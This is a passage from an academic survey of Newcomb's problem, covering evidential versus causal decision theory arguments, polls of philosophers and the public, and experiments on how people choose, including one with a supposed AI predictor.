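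Evidentialists answer that the averages mix people who have heard different forecasts. People who bet on the Red Sox make more than those who bet on the Yankees if they know they will win their bets, and lose less if they know they will lose. EDT also recommends betting on the Yankees to people who haven't yet heard the forecast. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts and that his example is subtly incoherent.

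Wells accepts that the example fails and adds a difficulty for CDT. Suppose a causalist learns that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She should infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. But once she leans toward the Red Sox, she should infer that the Yankees will win. CDT therefore does not reliably recommend the Yankees.

Still, the evidentialist answer is awkward for anyone who uses the original taunt. People who bet on the Yankees do better on average because they hear good news more often, much as one-boxers do better because they find full boxes more often. Evidentialists discount the first advantage but count the second, so they need to explain why we should group people by what they know but not by what is in their boxes.

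Wells designed another case to give everyone equal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets you nothing extra. On average, you gain $1,000 if you take it for free and lose $2,000 if you buy it.

Next, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box, and sets a light:

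- If the box holds the check and the forecast is that you will take it free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that you will buy it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

You can look at the light at no cost before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If you see that the light is on and you buy the box, it must contain the check. If you take it free, there is a one-third chance of the bill. The same kind of reasoning applies when the light is off, and gives these evidential values:

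| | Buy for $3,000 | Take free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So an evidentialist who looks will buy the box whatever the light shows, and lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look. She then takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average, including the fee. A causalist looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Since a coin decided what was in the box, the evidentialist can't blame her losses on the predictor.

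The evidentialist might blame her worse results on being unable to commit herself in advance to taking the box free. Wells replies that the causalist cannot commit herself either and still does better. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, rejects the example on other grounds. He argues that it mixes several possible decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each of them. On Weatherson's (2024) summary of the complaint in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, the evidentialist expects at the first stage to follow EDT later and the causalist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence and cannot be fairly compared. Weatherson points out that the two also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, since a convinced causalist expects an empty box and a convinced evidentialist expects a full one. The original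 taunt is therefore also unfair if this difference makes comparisons unfair.

Weatherson also describes a game in which the two players have the same beliefs when they choose differently. Only you see how a fair coin lands. You then say "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted your strategy guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin and your call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
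| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", because the demon will have foreseen this answer and will guess correctly, which pays 44. But someone who says "up" after heads and "down" after tails tells the demon how the coin landed, and so gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "up" in both cases. The demon then learns nothing and guesses at random, for an average of 127.

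### Assigning acts and assigning dispositions

Patients who take a drug may do better for reasons unrelated to the drug, so medical researchers assign it at random. Greene proposes testing decision theories in a similar way, but with thought experiments, because the description of a problem already fixes how each group will do. On this view, the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about whether the experimenter should vary people's acts or the decision theories they follow.

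In a hypothetical experiment, the predictor examines 1,000 people and fills the boxes of the 600 it expects to one-box. The experimenter then tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they take one box or both. About 60 percent of each group will have a full box. The one-boxers will average about $600,000 and the two-boxers about $601,000, with some variation due to chance.

Now suppose that before the prediction, the experimenter gives half the participants, chosen at random, a firm disposition to one-box and the other half a firm disposition to two-box. If the predictor detects these dispositions with 90 percent accuracy, the one-boxers earn much more on average.

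| What the experimenter assigns at random | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (people choose for themselves) | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| The act, after the prediction | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| The disposition, before the prediction | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A causalist can accept every row, since CDT favors committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards. An evidentialist will say that assigning acts by coin toss spoils the problem. The predictor cannot foresee the coin, so it is right only half the time, and an act is no longer evidence about what is in the box.

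The first and third rows contain the same figures, but the smoking lesion case shows that observing people differs from assigning their dispositions. If people choose for themselves, smokers get cancer far more often than abstainers, so a record of who does well favors abstaining. If the experimenter assigns the act or the disposition at random, the lesion is equally common in both groups, and smokers do better because they enjoy smoking. Anyone who thinks you should smoke in this case already believes that a record of how people fare can mislead.

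Assigning dispositions therefore favors one-boxing and smoking, the combination that FDT recommends. It also favors leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. Greene calls theories that aim at this kind of result "success-first" and finds several existing ones unsatisfactory. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans made earlier, but has no such plan if nobody mentioned the predictor until the boxes were full. Christopher Meacham's theory recommends the strategy you would have picked before you had any evidence. In a causal version, that strategy depends on how likely you would then have thought it that the prediction was still to come. Greene doubts that this probability has a definite value. Greene thinks FDT might avoid the difficulty, and would judge FDT by the same kind of experiment.

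Greene judges whether an act is rational by the success of the disposition that produces it, and finds it odd for rationality to be a handicap among people with equal abilities, beliefs and luck. The predictor doesn't punish rationality as such, because it responds only to the choice it expects, whatever theory leads to that choice. By contrast, if a demon killed everyone who believed in CDT, Greene would not count the deaths against CDT, just as we would ignore a drug trial in which someone had poisoned the patients taking the drug.

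A causalist can reply that having a good disposition is different from choosing a good act. The experiments do not settle which one "rational" refers to. They also depend on when the prediction is made. If it was made before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and Greene agrees that the better results of one-boxers would then not be evidence about her rationality.

Whether followers of CDT end up poorer also depends on how the predictor works. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person in front of the boxes or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into them. CDT then recommends taking one box, because your choice may cause it to be filled. Against such a predictor, followers of CDT would end up as rich as followers of EDT.

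### Shocks at Newcomb University

The causalist reply is harder to accept when agents who follow causal decision theory end up in pain than when they end up with $1,000. In Elga's (2019) short play *Newcomb University*, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches. If it predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him either way, but slightly worse if he doesn't touch it. If it predicts that he won't touch it, it doesn't shock him, and it plays a pleasant melody if he does touch it.

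Causey is better off touching the outlet whatever it has predicted, so he touches it. He gets a shock almost every time and has never heard the melody. The children and most of the freshmen who walk past without touching the outlets are fine, and the cats learn to leave them alone.

Causal theorists can again reply that by the time Causey reaches an outlet, a shock is coming either way, and he picks the milder one. They can add that he should have trained himself out of the habit or found a job in another building. These answers are consistent, but they are harder to believe when Causey expects every outlet to hurt him and still reaches for the next one.

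Elga then does the same to EDT. Professor Evidentia wants to spare her visitor, Ms. Neutra, as much pain as possible. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted that she would not, it gave Neutra 20 shocks then. Evidentia therefore aims a stun gun at Neutra, since firing it is excellent evidence that Neutra will have suffered only one shock in total instead of 20. Neutra remembers what happened last week and tries to tell her. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew, EDT would recommend not firing, and the device would have predicted that.

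Both professors seem absurd, yet their situations have the same structure, and hardly any decision theorist holds a view on which both act irrationally. Elga suspects that our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the cases. We may not fully believe the descriptions and instead picture an ordinary outlet and an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors took seriously enough the possibility that the outlet and detector were ordinary, CDT would require Causey to stop and EDT would require Evidentia to stop. Elga concludes that each side should also explain why the opposite answer is tempting.

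### Taking money from causal decision theorists

Causey never had the option of a day without shocks, at least as causalists count options. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case in which a causalist could walk away at no cost but does not. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

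Whichever box you buy has only a 25 percent chance of containing the $3, so you lose 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT recommends buying a box. The seller left at most one box empty, so you must think at least one of them is at least 50 percent likely to hold the money. CDT calculates the expected gain from buying that box as at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. As soon as you pay, you will realize that you probably bought the empty one.

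Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causalist treats her Tuesday choice like any other future event. She expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so she pays the 20 cents. She has then lost money for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

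The main reply is that a causalist could make herself unpredictable. If she tosses a coin that the seller cannot foresee, she finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT never gives her a positive reason to toss the coin, since tossing it is never better than buying the box she thinks more likely to be full. A seller who can see her toss it could also empty the boxes. And a deterministic computer program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has read its code.

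The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately, either. With 60 percent accuracy, she could put $2.25 instead of $3 in each box she fills. Buyers would then lose 10 cents on average, even though a buyer using CDT would expect to gain at least 12.5 cents from one of the boxes.

This is a stronger objection to standard CDT than the original taunt, because the causalist can't say that she had no better option. But it is not yet an argument for one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves describe a modified causal theory for people who do not settle on a single probability for each box. The theory judges each option by the least favorable probabilities that the person takes seriously. It recommends buying nothing here and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

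The scheme also doesn't settle how causalists should compare winnings. Someone who buys either box loses 25 cents on average, but in the same situations the other would have gained her $1.25. Gallow's two-boxer meets this difficulty in a similar game with two doors, where both choices fail the proposed fair comparison. She eventually concludes that rationality shows in how much wealth people create, not in how much they end up with.

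### When winnings are evidence

The record of one-boxers' riches has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the problem is set up so that one-boxers finish ahead whether or not one-boxing is rational. To draw a conclusion about rationality, we also need a principle about which people to compare, and each theory has its own. According to Schwarz, Ahmed compares people who have the same information, while Schwarz himself compares people who face the same facts outside their control. Defenders of FDT group situations more broadly still. Schwarz thinks none of them can justify their grouping without begging the question.

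Weatherson's game also suggests that we may learn little about a theory's reasoning from a single problem in which it wins. EDT and Gallow's theory disagree only about what to say after tails, and the prize of 400 plays no part in that disagreement. But if that prize were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, even though neither theory's recommendations would change.

A record of winnings can support one theory over another when both sides agree on what makes the comparison fair and the result could have gone either way. Greene describes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. The standard game-theoretic advice is to pick at random, which succeeds half the time, but a large majority of people say heads. If 80 percent do, two strangers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the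 time, and someone who says heads will match a stranger 80 percent of the time. No predictor has favored the people who say heads, and nobody could have worked out from the rules alone that heads was the better answer.

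## Polls of philosophers and the public

Nozick took the first informal poll on Newcomb's problem. In 1969 he reported that almost all the friends and students he had asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. Each side thought "that the opposing half is just being silly", as quoted in the review *Newcomb's Problem* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Later polls of many more people found that philosophers lean toward taking two boxes, decision theorists strongly favor two, and most other groups lean toward one.

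### What the polls asked and found

After Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, the magazine's readers sent in their answers. Greene and colleagues report in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* that 483 of 652 would take one box. These readers had just seen an argument for each side, so their answers partly reflected which argument they found more persuasive.

The Guardian polled its readers on Newcomb's problem in 2016, using a version with sums in pounds and a predictor that had never been wrong. Filosofisk tidskrift's *Notiser* (2017), the news column of a Swedish philosophy journal, reports that 53.5 percent chose one box and 46.5 percent chose both. In both polls, people chose whether to take part, so neither result is a reliable estimate for the general public.

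The best-known polls of philosophers are the PhilPapers surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2009, they put 30 questions to professional philosophers, and 931 from 99 leading departments replied (Bourget and Chalmers 2013). In 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed the survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39 percent favored two boxes, 31 percent favored one, and most of the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

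The table leaves out everyone who did not pick a side. It also includes a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers.

| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 (652 people) | 74% | 26% |
| Guardian readers, 2016 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 (75) | 53% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 (490) | 40% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 (27) | 30% | 70% |
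| Philosophers, 2020 (about 750) | 44% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (about 45) | 22% | 78% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 (804) | 90% | 10% |

Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find and saw much the same pattern. Decision theorists favored two boxes more than other philosophers did, and most other groups leaned toward one box. The largest polls were the most evenly split.

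Some of these groups are very small. With only 75 undergraduates, the true share of one-boxers among students like them could easily be anywhere from 42 to 65 percent. The results also do not show what people think before they are taught about the problem. More than half of the 217 students surveyed said they were not familiar enough with it to answer, so those who picked a side had probably already encountered it, perhaps in a lecture.

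The difference between decision theorists and other philosophers in 2020 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the difference is growing. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* finds that decision theorists moved further toward two-boxing between the surveys, but the samples compared were 31 and 22 people.

### Why decision theorists might favor two boxes

Carl Shulman would take one box, but in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* he sees most experts' preference for two-boxing as a reason to re-examine his view. The strength of that reason depends on why experts differ from everyone else.

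The explanation most favorable to CDT is that decision theorists understand the problem better. But they could understand the set-up better without being better at seeing which choice is rational. If 20 in every 100 beginners take one box only because they think their choice can change what is in it, and they switch to taking both once a teacher corrects them, one-boxing will fall by 20 percentage points whichever theory is right. A shift to two-boxing among people who had understood the set-up from the start would be better evidence for CDT, provided they would have been less likely to shift if one-boxing were rational.

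Two-boxers may also be more likely to enter the field, without anyone changing their mind. In 2009, undergraduates favored one box by 40 to 35, while decision theorists favored two by 19 to 8. For selection alone to explain this difference, two-boxers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become decision theorists.

Decision theorists differ from other philosophers in ways their training is unlikely to explain. In the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of −0.13 between specializing in decision theory and favoring one box in Newcomb's problem. The correlation with favoring capitalism over socialism was slightly stronger, at 0.15. Both figures are low partly because so few philosophers specialize in decision theory. Courses on the subject don't usually argue for capitalism, so the difference over capitalism probably reflects who enters the field, and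 the difference over Newcomb's problem might too.

Shulman similarly found in the 2009 results that philosophers who favored two boxes were more likely to be atheists and to think consciousness is physical. Decision theorists also held both views more often than other philosophers did. The same general outlook could therefore attract someone to both decision theory and two-boxing.

Students may also pick up two-boxing from their teachers. In Elga's play, Professor Causey explains that the freshmen who avoid electric shocks haven't yet taken his course, Advanced Causal Decision Theory. A graduate student may know exactly what her supervisor thinks, but pressure to agree with the whole profession seems less likely, because Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about their colleagues' views.

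Whatever the cause, it probably acts early in a career. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took both surveys, support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points in eleven years. The shift on Newcomb's problem was not among the ten largest, the smallest of which was about three points. Switches in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but philosophers who already had jobs did not generally move toward two-boxing.

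Comparing other specialisms doesn't help much. Among respondents from leading departments, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found only two fields that favored one box: ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, with 17 respondents, and aesthetics, with 14. The post suggests that people in these fields may answer more like the general public because they have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy. It notes that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality should fit that description too, but the 13 respondents in that field favored two boxes by 54 percent to 23. These groups are so small that the pattern and the exception may both be meaningless.

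To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same students over time. They could ask about the problem before the first lecture, after the course, and again when some of the students become decision theorists. If selection is responsible, individual students will mostly keep their answers, but one-boxers will be more likely to leave the field. If students change their answers, randomly assigning them to lecturers who favor one box or two would help. Influence from teachers would move each class toward its lecturer's view. If both classes moved toward two boxes, including students who had passed a comprehension test at the start, better understanding would be a more plausible explanation. Comparing anonymous answers with a show of hands would give some idea of the effect of peer pressure.

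### Why LessWrong readers favor one box

In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two. Another 53 were unsure, 86 did not understand the question and 240 gave no answer. The same explanations could apply here, but they would have to account for a majority that favors one-boxing instead of two-boxing.

LessWrong readers might understand something that academic decision theorists have overlooked. Many of these readers think about how to design programs that make decisions, and computer scientists have studied programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Shulman guesses that new graduate students who read this work would tend to shift toward one-boxing, but he doubts that it would turn a nearly three-to-one majority for two-boxing into a nine-to-one majority for one-boxing.

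Selection could explain some of the rest. One commenter on Shulman's post had first encountered the problem elsewhere and already found one-boxing obvious. Such people may feel at home on the forum and stay, while two-boxers lose interest.

The forum's one-sided essays, or social pressure, may also have persuaded readers. Another commenter proposed a useful control group of people who resemble typical LessWrong readers but have never read about the problem there. If nine in ten of them also chose one box, the forum's essays could not be the main cause. If they split evenly, the essays and social pressure would be more likely explanations, though the comparison would not show whether the essays had persuaded people with good arguments or bad ones.

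### Choosing while unsure which theory is right

A philosopher who thinks CDT is probably correct might still take one box if the money were real, because more can be at stake if a theory that recommends one-boxing is correct. Shulman makes this point in an earlier post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*. Someone with a 1 in 10 credence in such theories might take one box when the possible prize is a thousand times the sure sum, but both boxes when it is only twice as large.

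Suppose you are 10 percent confident in EDT and 90 percent confident in CDT, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. One way to hedge is to multiply how much each theory favors its choice by your confidence in that theory. The table shows the results for the usual sums and for a prize of $1,500 against a sure $1,000.

| | $1,000,000 against $1,000 | $1,500 against $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
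| EDT favors one box by | $799,000 | $200 |
| Weighted at 10% | $79,900 | $20 |
| CDT favors two boxes by | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Weighted at 90% | $900 | $900 |
| Choice after hedging | One box | Two boxes |

More generally, let p be your credence in EDT, and as before let R be the predictor's accuracy, M the possible prize and K the sure sum. EDT favors one-boxing by (2R − 1) × M − K, and CDT favors two-boxing by K. Weighting these by p and 1 − p and simplifying, you should take one box when

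p × (2R − 1) × M > K

If your credence in EDT is 10 percent and the predictor is 90 percent reliable, you should take one box when the prize is more than 12.5 times the sure sum. At the usual ratio of 1,000 to 1, any credence in EDT above 1 in 800 is enough.

Of the 31 decision theorists in the 2009 survey, 13 accepted two boxes and 6 leaned that way, while 7 accepted one box and 1 leaned that way. If they were all reporting which theory they think is correct, many of the two-boxers might still take one box in practice. If they were reporting what they would actually do after hedging, the two-boxers must have been extremely confident that EDT is wrong, and few philosophers who merely lean toward two boxes can be that sure.

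The wording of the Newcomb question leaves unclear whether respondents meant what they would do or what one ought to do. On PhilPeople's page for the 2020 survey, the question about a machine that provides pleasant experiences includes the words "would you enter?", and the trolley problem includes "what ought one do?" Newcomb's problem has only "one box or two boxes?" Some of the apparent gap between experts and the public could arise because philosophers tend to report a theory while newspaper readers say what they would do. Asking both groups what they would do and what one ought to do would show how much of the gap this explains.

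Hedging does not seem to explain the majority on LessWrong. Shulman asked its readers for the lowest ratio of prize to sure sum at which they would take one box. With a perfect predictor, the formula above becomes M/K > 1/p, so someone who would one-box at any ratio above 1.25 is at least 80 percent confident in one-boxing. Seventy-seven percent of respondents indicated at least that much confidence, and a majority indicated 99 percent or more.

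At least five people said they would take one box even at a ratio of 1, where EDT is indifferent if the predictor is perfect and otherwise recommends taking both. One commenter worried that people were choosing "one box" as a slogan, even when the reason for it no longer applied. Some respondents may have meant only that they would take one box at any ratio above 1.

Researchers can vary the sums offered to people or language models to see whether their choices depend on the stakes, but this doesn't show why they do. A person who is 10 percent confident in EDT should switch from two boxes to one when the ratio of the larger sum to the smaller rises past 12.5. A causal reasoner who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her choice determines what is in the box should switch at 10. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what they believe about the predictor.

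This way of hedging also assumes that we can compare the two theories' figures. A committed causalist will say that the $799,000 only measures how welcome the news of one-boxing would be. On this view, it is not a benefit of one-boxing, and giving it a small weight does not make it a reason to one-box.

A commenter on *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* raised another difficulty. The commenter had worked on the idea with William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about uncertainty between decision theories, before they discovered that Nozick had already considered it. They also found that a hedger who faces two Newcomb's problems with different stakes can take one box in the first and both in the second. With the sums in the table above, EDT recommends one box both times and CDT recommends two, so the hedger's pair of choices is wrong according to each theory. The commenter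 counted this against the theories, though a defender of either could count it against hedging.

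## Controlled experiments with Newcomb's problem

Experimenters can check that people understand Newcomb's problem, pay them according to their choices, and randomly assign them different descriptions of it, whereas pollsters usually give one fixed description to whoever is willing to answer. Several teams have run experiments since 1979 that do at least some of this. The share of people taking one box has ranged from one in three to nine in ten.

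### The first experiments

MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the earliest controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene and colleagues see two weaknesses in the study. The sample was so small that the true share of one-boxers among people like the participants could be anywhere from about 67 to 99 percent. The participants may also have believed that their choice affected the earlier prediction, in which case CDT would also recommend taking one box.

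Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this belief out in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They described the predictor as a computer program that worked from an existing database. Neal reports the stakes as 20 points for certain and a closed box with either 250 points or nothing. Participants read that 92 percent of the people who took only the closed box had found the points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Of 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took only the closed box.

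With these figures, the theories clearly disagree. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and that of two-boxing is 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. But the program was fictitious, and participants had only the experimenters' word for its record. On Neal's definition, people face a genuine Newcomb problem only if their evidence for the set-up is strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being wrong about it. A participant could take one box on causal grounds if she thought a trick, such as a program that fills the box after she chooses, was more than 8 percent likely (20/250).

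Shafir and Tversky interpreted one-boxing as a failure to think through consequences. In their view, people who don't know whether the opaque box is full or empty may never consider each case in turn and notice that taking both boxes pays more in either one. Neal describes concretely how his own predictors work, partly so that uncertainty alone will not incline people toward one box.

Shafir and Tversky also proposed that one-boxers engage in quasi-magical thinking, acting as if they could influence the outcome even though they don't believe they can. According to Greene and colleagues, Shafir and Tversky reached this conclusion by assuming that there is no reason to take one box without backward causation. That assumption takes CDT for granted, since EDT gives a reason to one-box even without backward causation.

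### Predicting choices from mouse movements

Experimenters can predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem with some success, without inventing a record for the predictor. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while they read about the task and while they decided. They used these movements to correctly predict 73 percent of the choices before participants made them.

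If the predictor were right 73 percent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT would recommend one box whenever the prize was more than about 2.2 times the sure sum. But Tabatabaeian and colleagues published only a short abstract, which omits the number of participants, the stakes and how many people chose each option. The split matters because if 73 percent of the participants made the same choice, a program that always predicted that choice would have been just as accurate without tracking the mouse.

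The movements may reveal more about how people decide. Their consistency before and during the decision was related to how long people took, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues think participants were undecided and drawn to both options. Recording only the final choice misses this, because someone who barely settled on one box counts the same as someone who never considered taking two.

### Two experiments with opposite majorities

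Greene and colleagues ran two online experiments that used nearly the same story. A game show host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted your answer. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1,000,000 went into your bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. The sums were imaginary, and participants received a flat fee.

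| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | From information it collected before the show |
| Comprehension questions about the problem | Two | Four |
| People who took part | 343 | 320 |
| People left after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

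A difference of 51 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Greene and colleagues added the sentence about collecting information to discourage the idea that the machine sees the future. They doubt that this sentence caused most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained their predictor and still found that most participants chose one box. They suspect that the comprehension questions were the main cause.

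In the first experiment, the two questions covered only the cases in which the machine is right. Participants had to answer that someone who refuses as predicted gets $1,000,000, and that someone who takes the money as predicted gets $1,000. These are the two figures in the usual argument for one-boxing. The second experiment added the cases in which the machine is wrong, so that participants worked through the whole payoff table, which is where the dominance argument starts. In each experiment the comprehension test was therefore also a partial rehearsal of one side's case. (The published list of four questions prints one of them twice and leaves out the case in which you take the money as predicted. This is probably a misprint, because Greene and colleagues write that they presented all four outcomes. If participants really saw that list, it pushed them toward two boxes even harder.)

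Greene and colleagues think the extra questions made it obvious that the money is either in the account or not, whatever you now choose. That may be right, but they changed the questions, the story and the platform together. People on Prolific may differ from people on Mechanical Turk, and the new sentence may have an effect only when combined with the new questions. An experimenter could test which changes mattered by randomly assigning people on each platform to one of four versions, with or without the new sentence and with two questions or four.

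Even then, the questions could either change how people think about the problem or screen out people who think about it in a certain way. In both experiments, Greene and colleagues excluded about 71 percent of participants for failing attention checks, not following instructions or answering any comprehension question incorrectly. Some of those questions were about a separate story involving a pill, so a person could understand Newcomb's problem and still be excluded.

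It makes sense to exclude people who misread the payoffs, because their choices are not responses to Newcomb's problem. But the remaining 29 percent are an unusual group, so their choices are weak evidence of what most people would do. If everyone excluded from the first experiment had taken both boxes, only 24 percent of the full sample would have been one-boxers. If everyone excluded from the second had taken one box, 81 percent would have been one-boxers. The true figures are probably less extreme, but counting the excluded people could reverse either majority. It would help to report their choices and to ask half the participants to choose before they see the comprehension questions.

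The questions also tested only whether participants knew the payoffs. A participant could answer all four correctly and still think her choice would affect what the machine had predicted. So we do not know how many of the 31 remaining one-boxers, or of the 84 in the first experiment, believed this.

These results clearly count against the Theory Choice Argument, which needs a stable majority for one-boxing. They count almost as much against citing a two-boxing majority in support of CDT, since a few lines of text and a different website may be enough to reverse that majority.

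### What two-boxers would like to learn

Causal theorists admit that it would be good news to learn that you had taken one box, since you would then almost certainly be rich. James Joyce distinguishes an act's auspiciousness, its value as news, from its efficacy, its value as a means of bringing about good results. He thinks people feel torn over Newcomb's problem because auspiciousness favors taking one box and efficacy favors taking both, and that they should choose by efficacy. If ordinary two-boxers reason like this, they should take the $1,000 but prefer to discover that they had refused it.

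Greene and colleagues tested this by asking participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

| | Prefer to learn they two-boxed | Prefer to learn they one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers, first experiment | 9 | 6 |
| One-boxers, first experiment | 8 | 76 |
| Two-boxers, second experiment | 56 | 5 |
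| One-boxers, second experiment | 1 | 30 |

Across the two experiments, 65 of 76 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. Greene and colleagues conclude that ordinary two-boxers generally don't draw Joyce's distinction, and that something else must explain their choice. This finding weakens one possible argument for CDT, that people take both boxes because they have a more sophisticated understanding of the problem. It doesn't affect Joyce's argument that they are right to take both.

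The result is less clear than the numbers make it look. Participants had just made their choice, and some may have wanted to appear consistent. Others may have thought the question was about which decision they would be proud of. For example, a two-boxer who thinks refusing $1,000 is foolish might not want to learn that she had refused it, even if she also learned that she was rich.

Many two-boxers may also have doubted that the machine could predict their choices. If you think its predictions are unrelated to what you choose, then learning that you took the extra $1,000 is good news worth $1,000, so EDT also recommends taking it. In that case, the answers of the 56 people in the second experiment who chose two boxes and preferred to learn that they had are not evidence of causal reasoning. The doubts about what one-boxing shows therefore apply to two-boxing too. Asking participants how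 likely they thought the million was, given each choice, would have resolved much of this doubt.

Greene and colleagues also tested whether people's choices in Newcomb's problem were linked to their attitudes to the past. Many people prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future, even when this leaves them worse off overall. Two-boxers did not have this preference more often than one-boxers, though they might be expected to, since they set aside what has already happened to the money. In the second experiment, 38 percent of two-boxers and 42 percent of one-boxers had it, and the first experiment found no significant difference either.

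### A supposed AI predictor and real money

The largest experiments are more recent and paid people according to their choices. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, recruited 1,305 people on Prolific for four studies. In three of them, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI system had already predicted their choice, that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone, and that nothing they did could change the contents. Naito and Shirado deliberately gave no information about the AI's accuracy. No prediction was actually made. In the first study, for example, the supposed prediction was always one-boxing, so everyone who took both boxes received $4.

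For comparison, other participants learned that a random device had determined what was in Box B. The payoffs were the same, but there had been no attempt to predict their choices.

| | "AI" predictor | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41.0% one-boxed | 26.0% |
| Study 2, no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Study 2, with interaction | 42.0% | 15.3% |

In the first study, the AI appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor, and the random device appeared as a spinning wheel. The second study, with 601 people, tested whether contact with the predictor made a difference. Some participants exchanged eight messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, summed up their personality, and then said it now knew what they would do. The conversation had no detectable effect beyond that of calling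 the predictor an "AI".

Naito and Shirado pooled both studies and found that the AI description multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Because they assigned the descriptions at random, this is good evidence that the description changed people's choices. No earlier experiment with Newcomb's problem supports a causal conclusion as firmly.

In the random groups, a wheel determined the box's contents, so a choice was no evidence about them, and EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. Between 15 and 26 percent of people in these groups still took one box, although they had passed a comprehension check. Some of the one-boxers in the AI groups presumably made the same unidentified mistake. The AI description accounts for the rest of the one-boxing in those groups, which is 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second.

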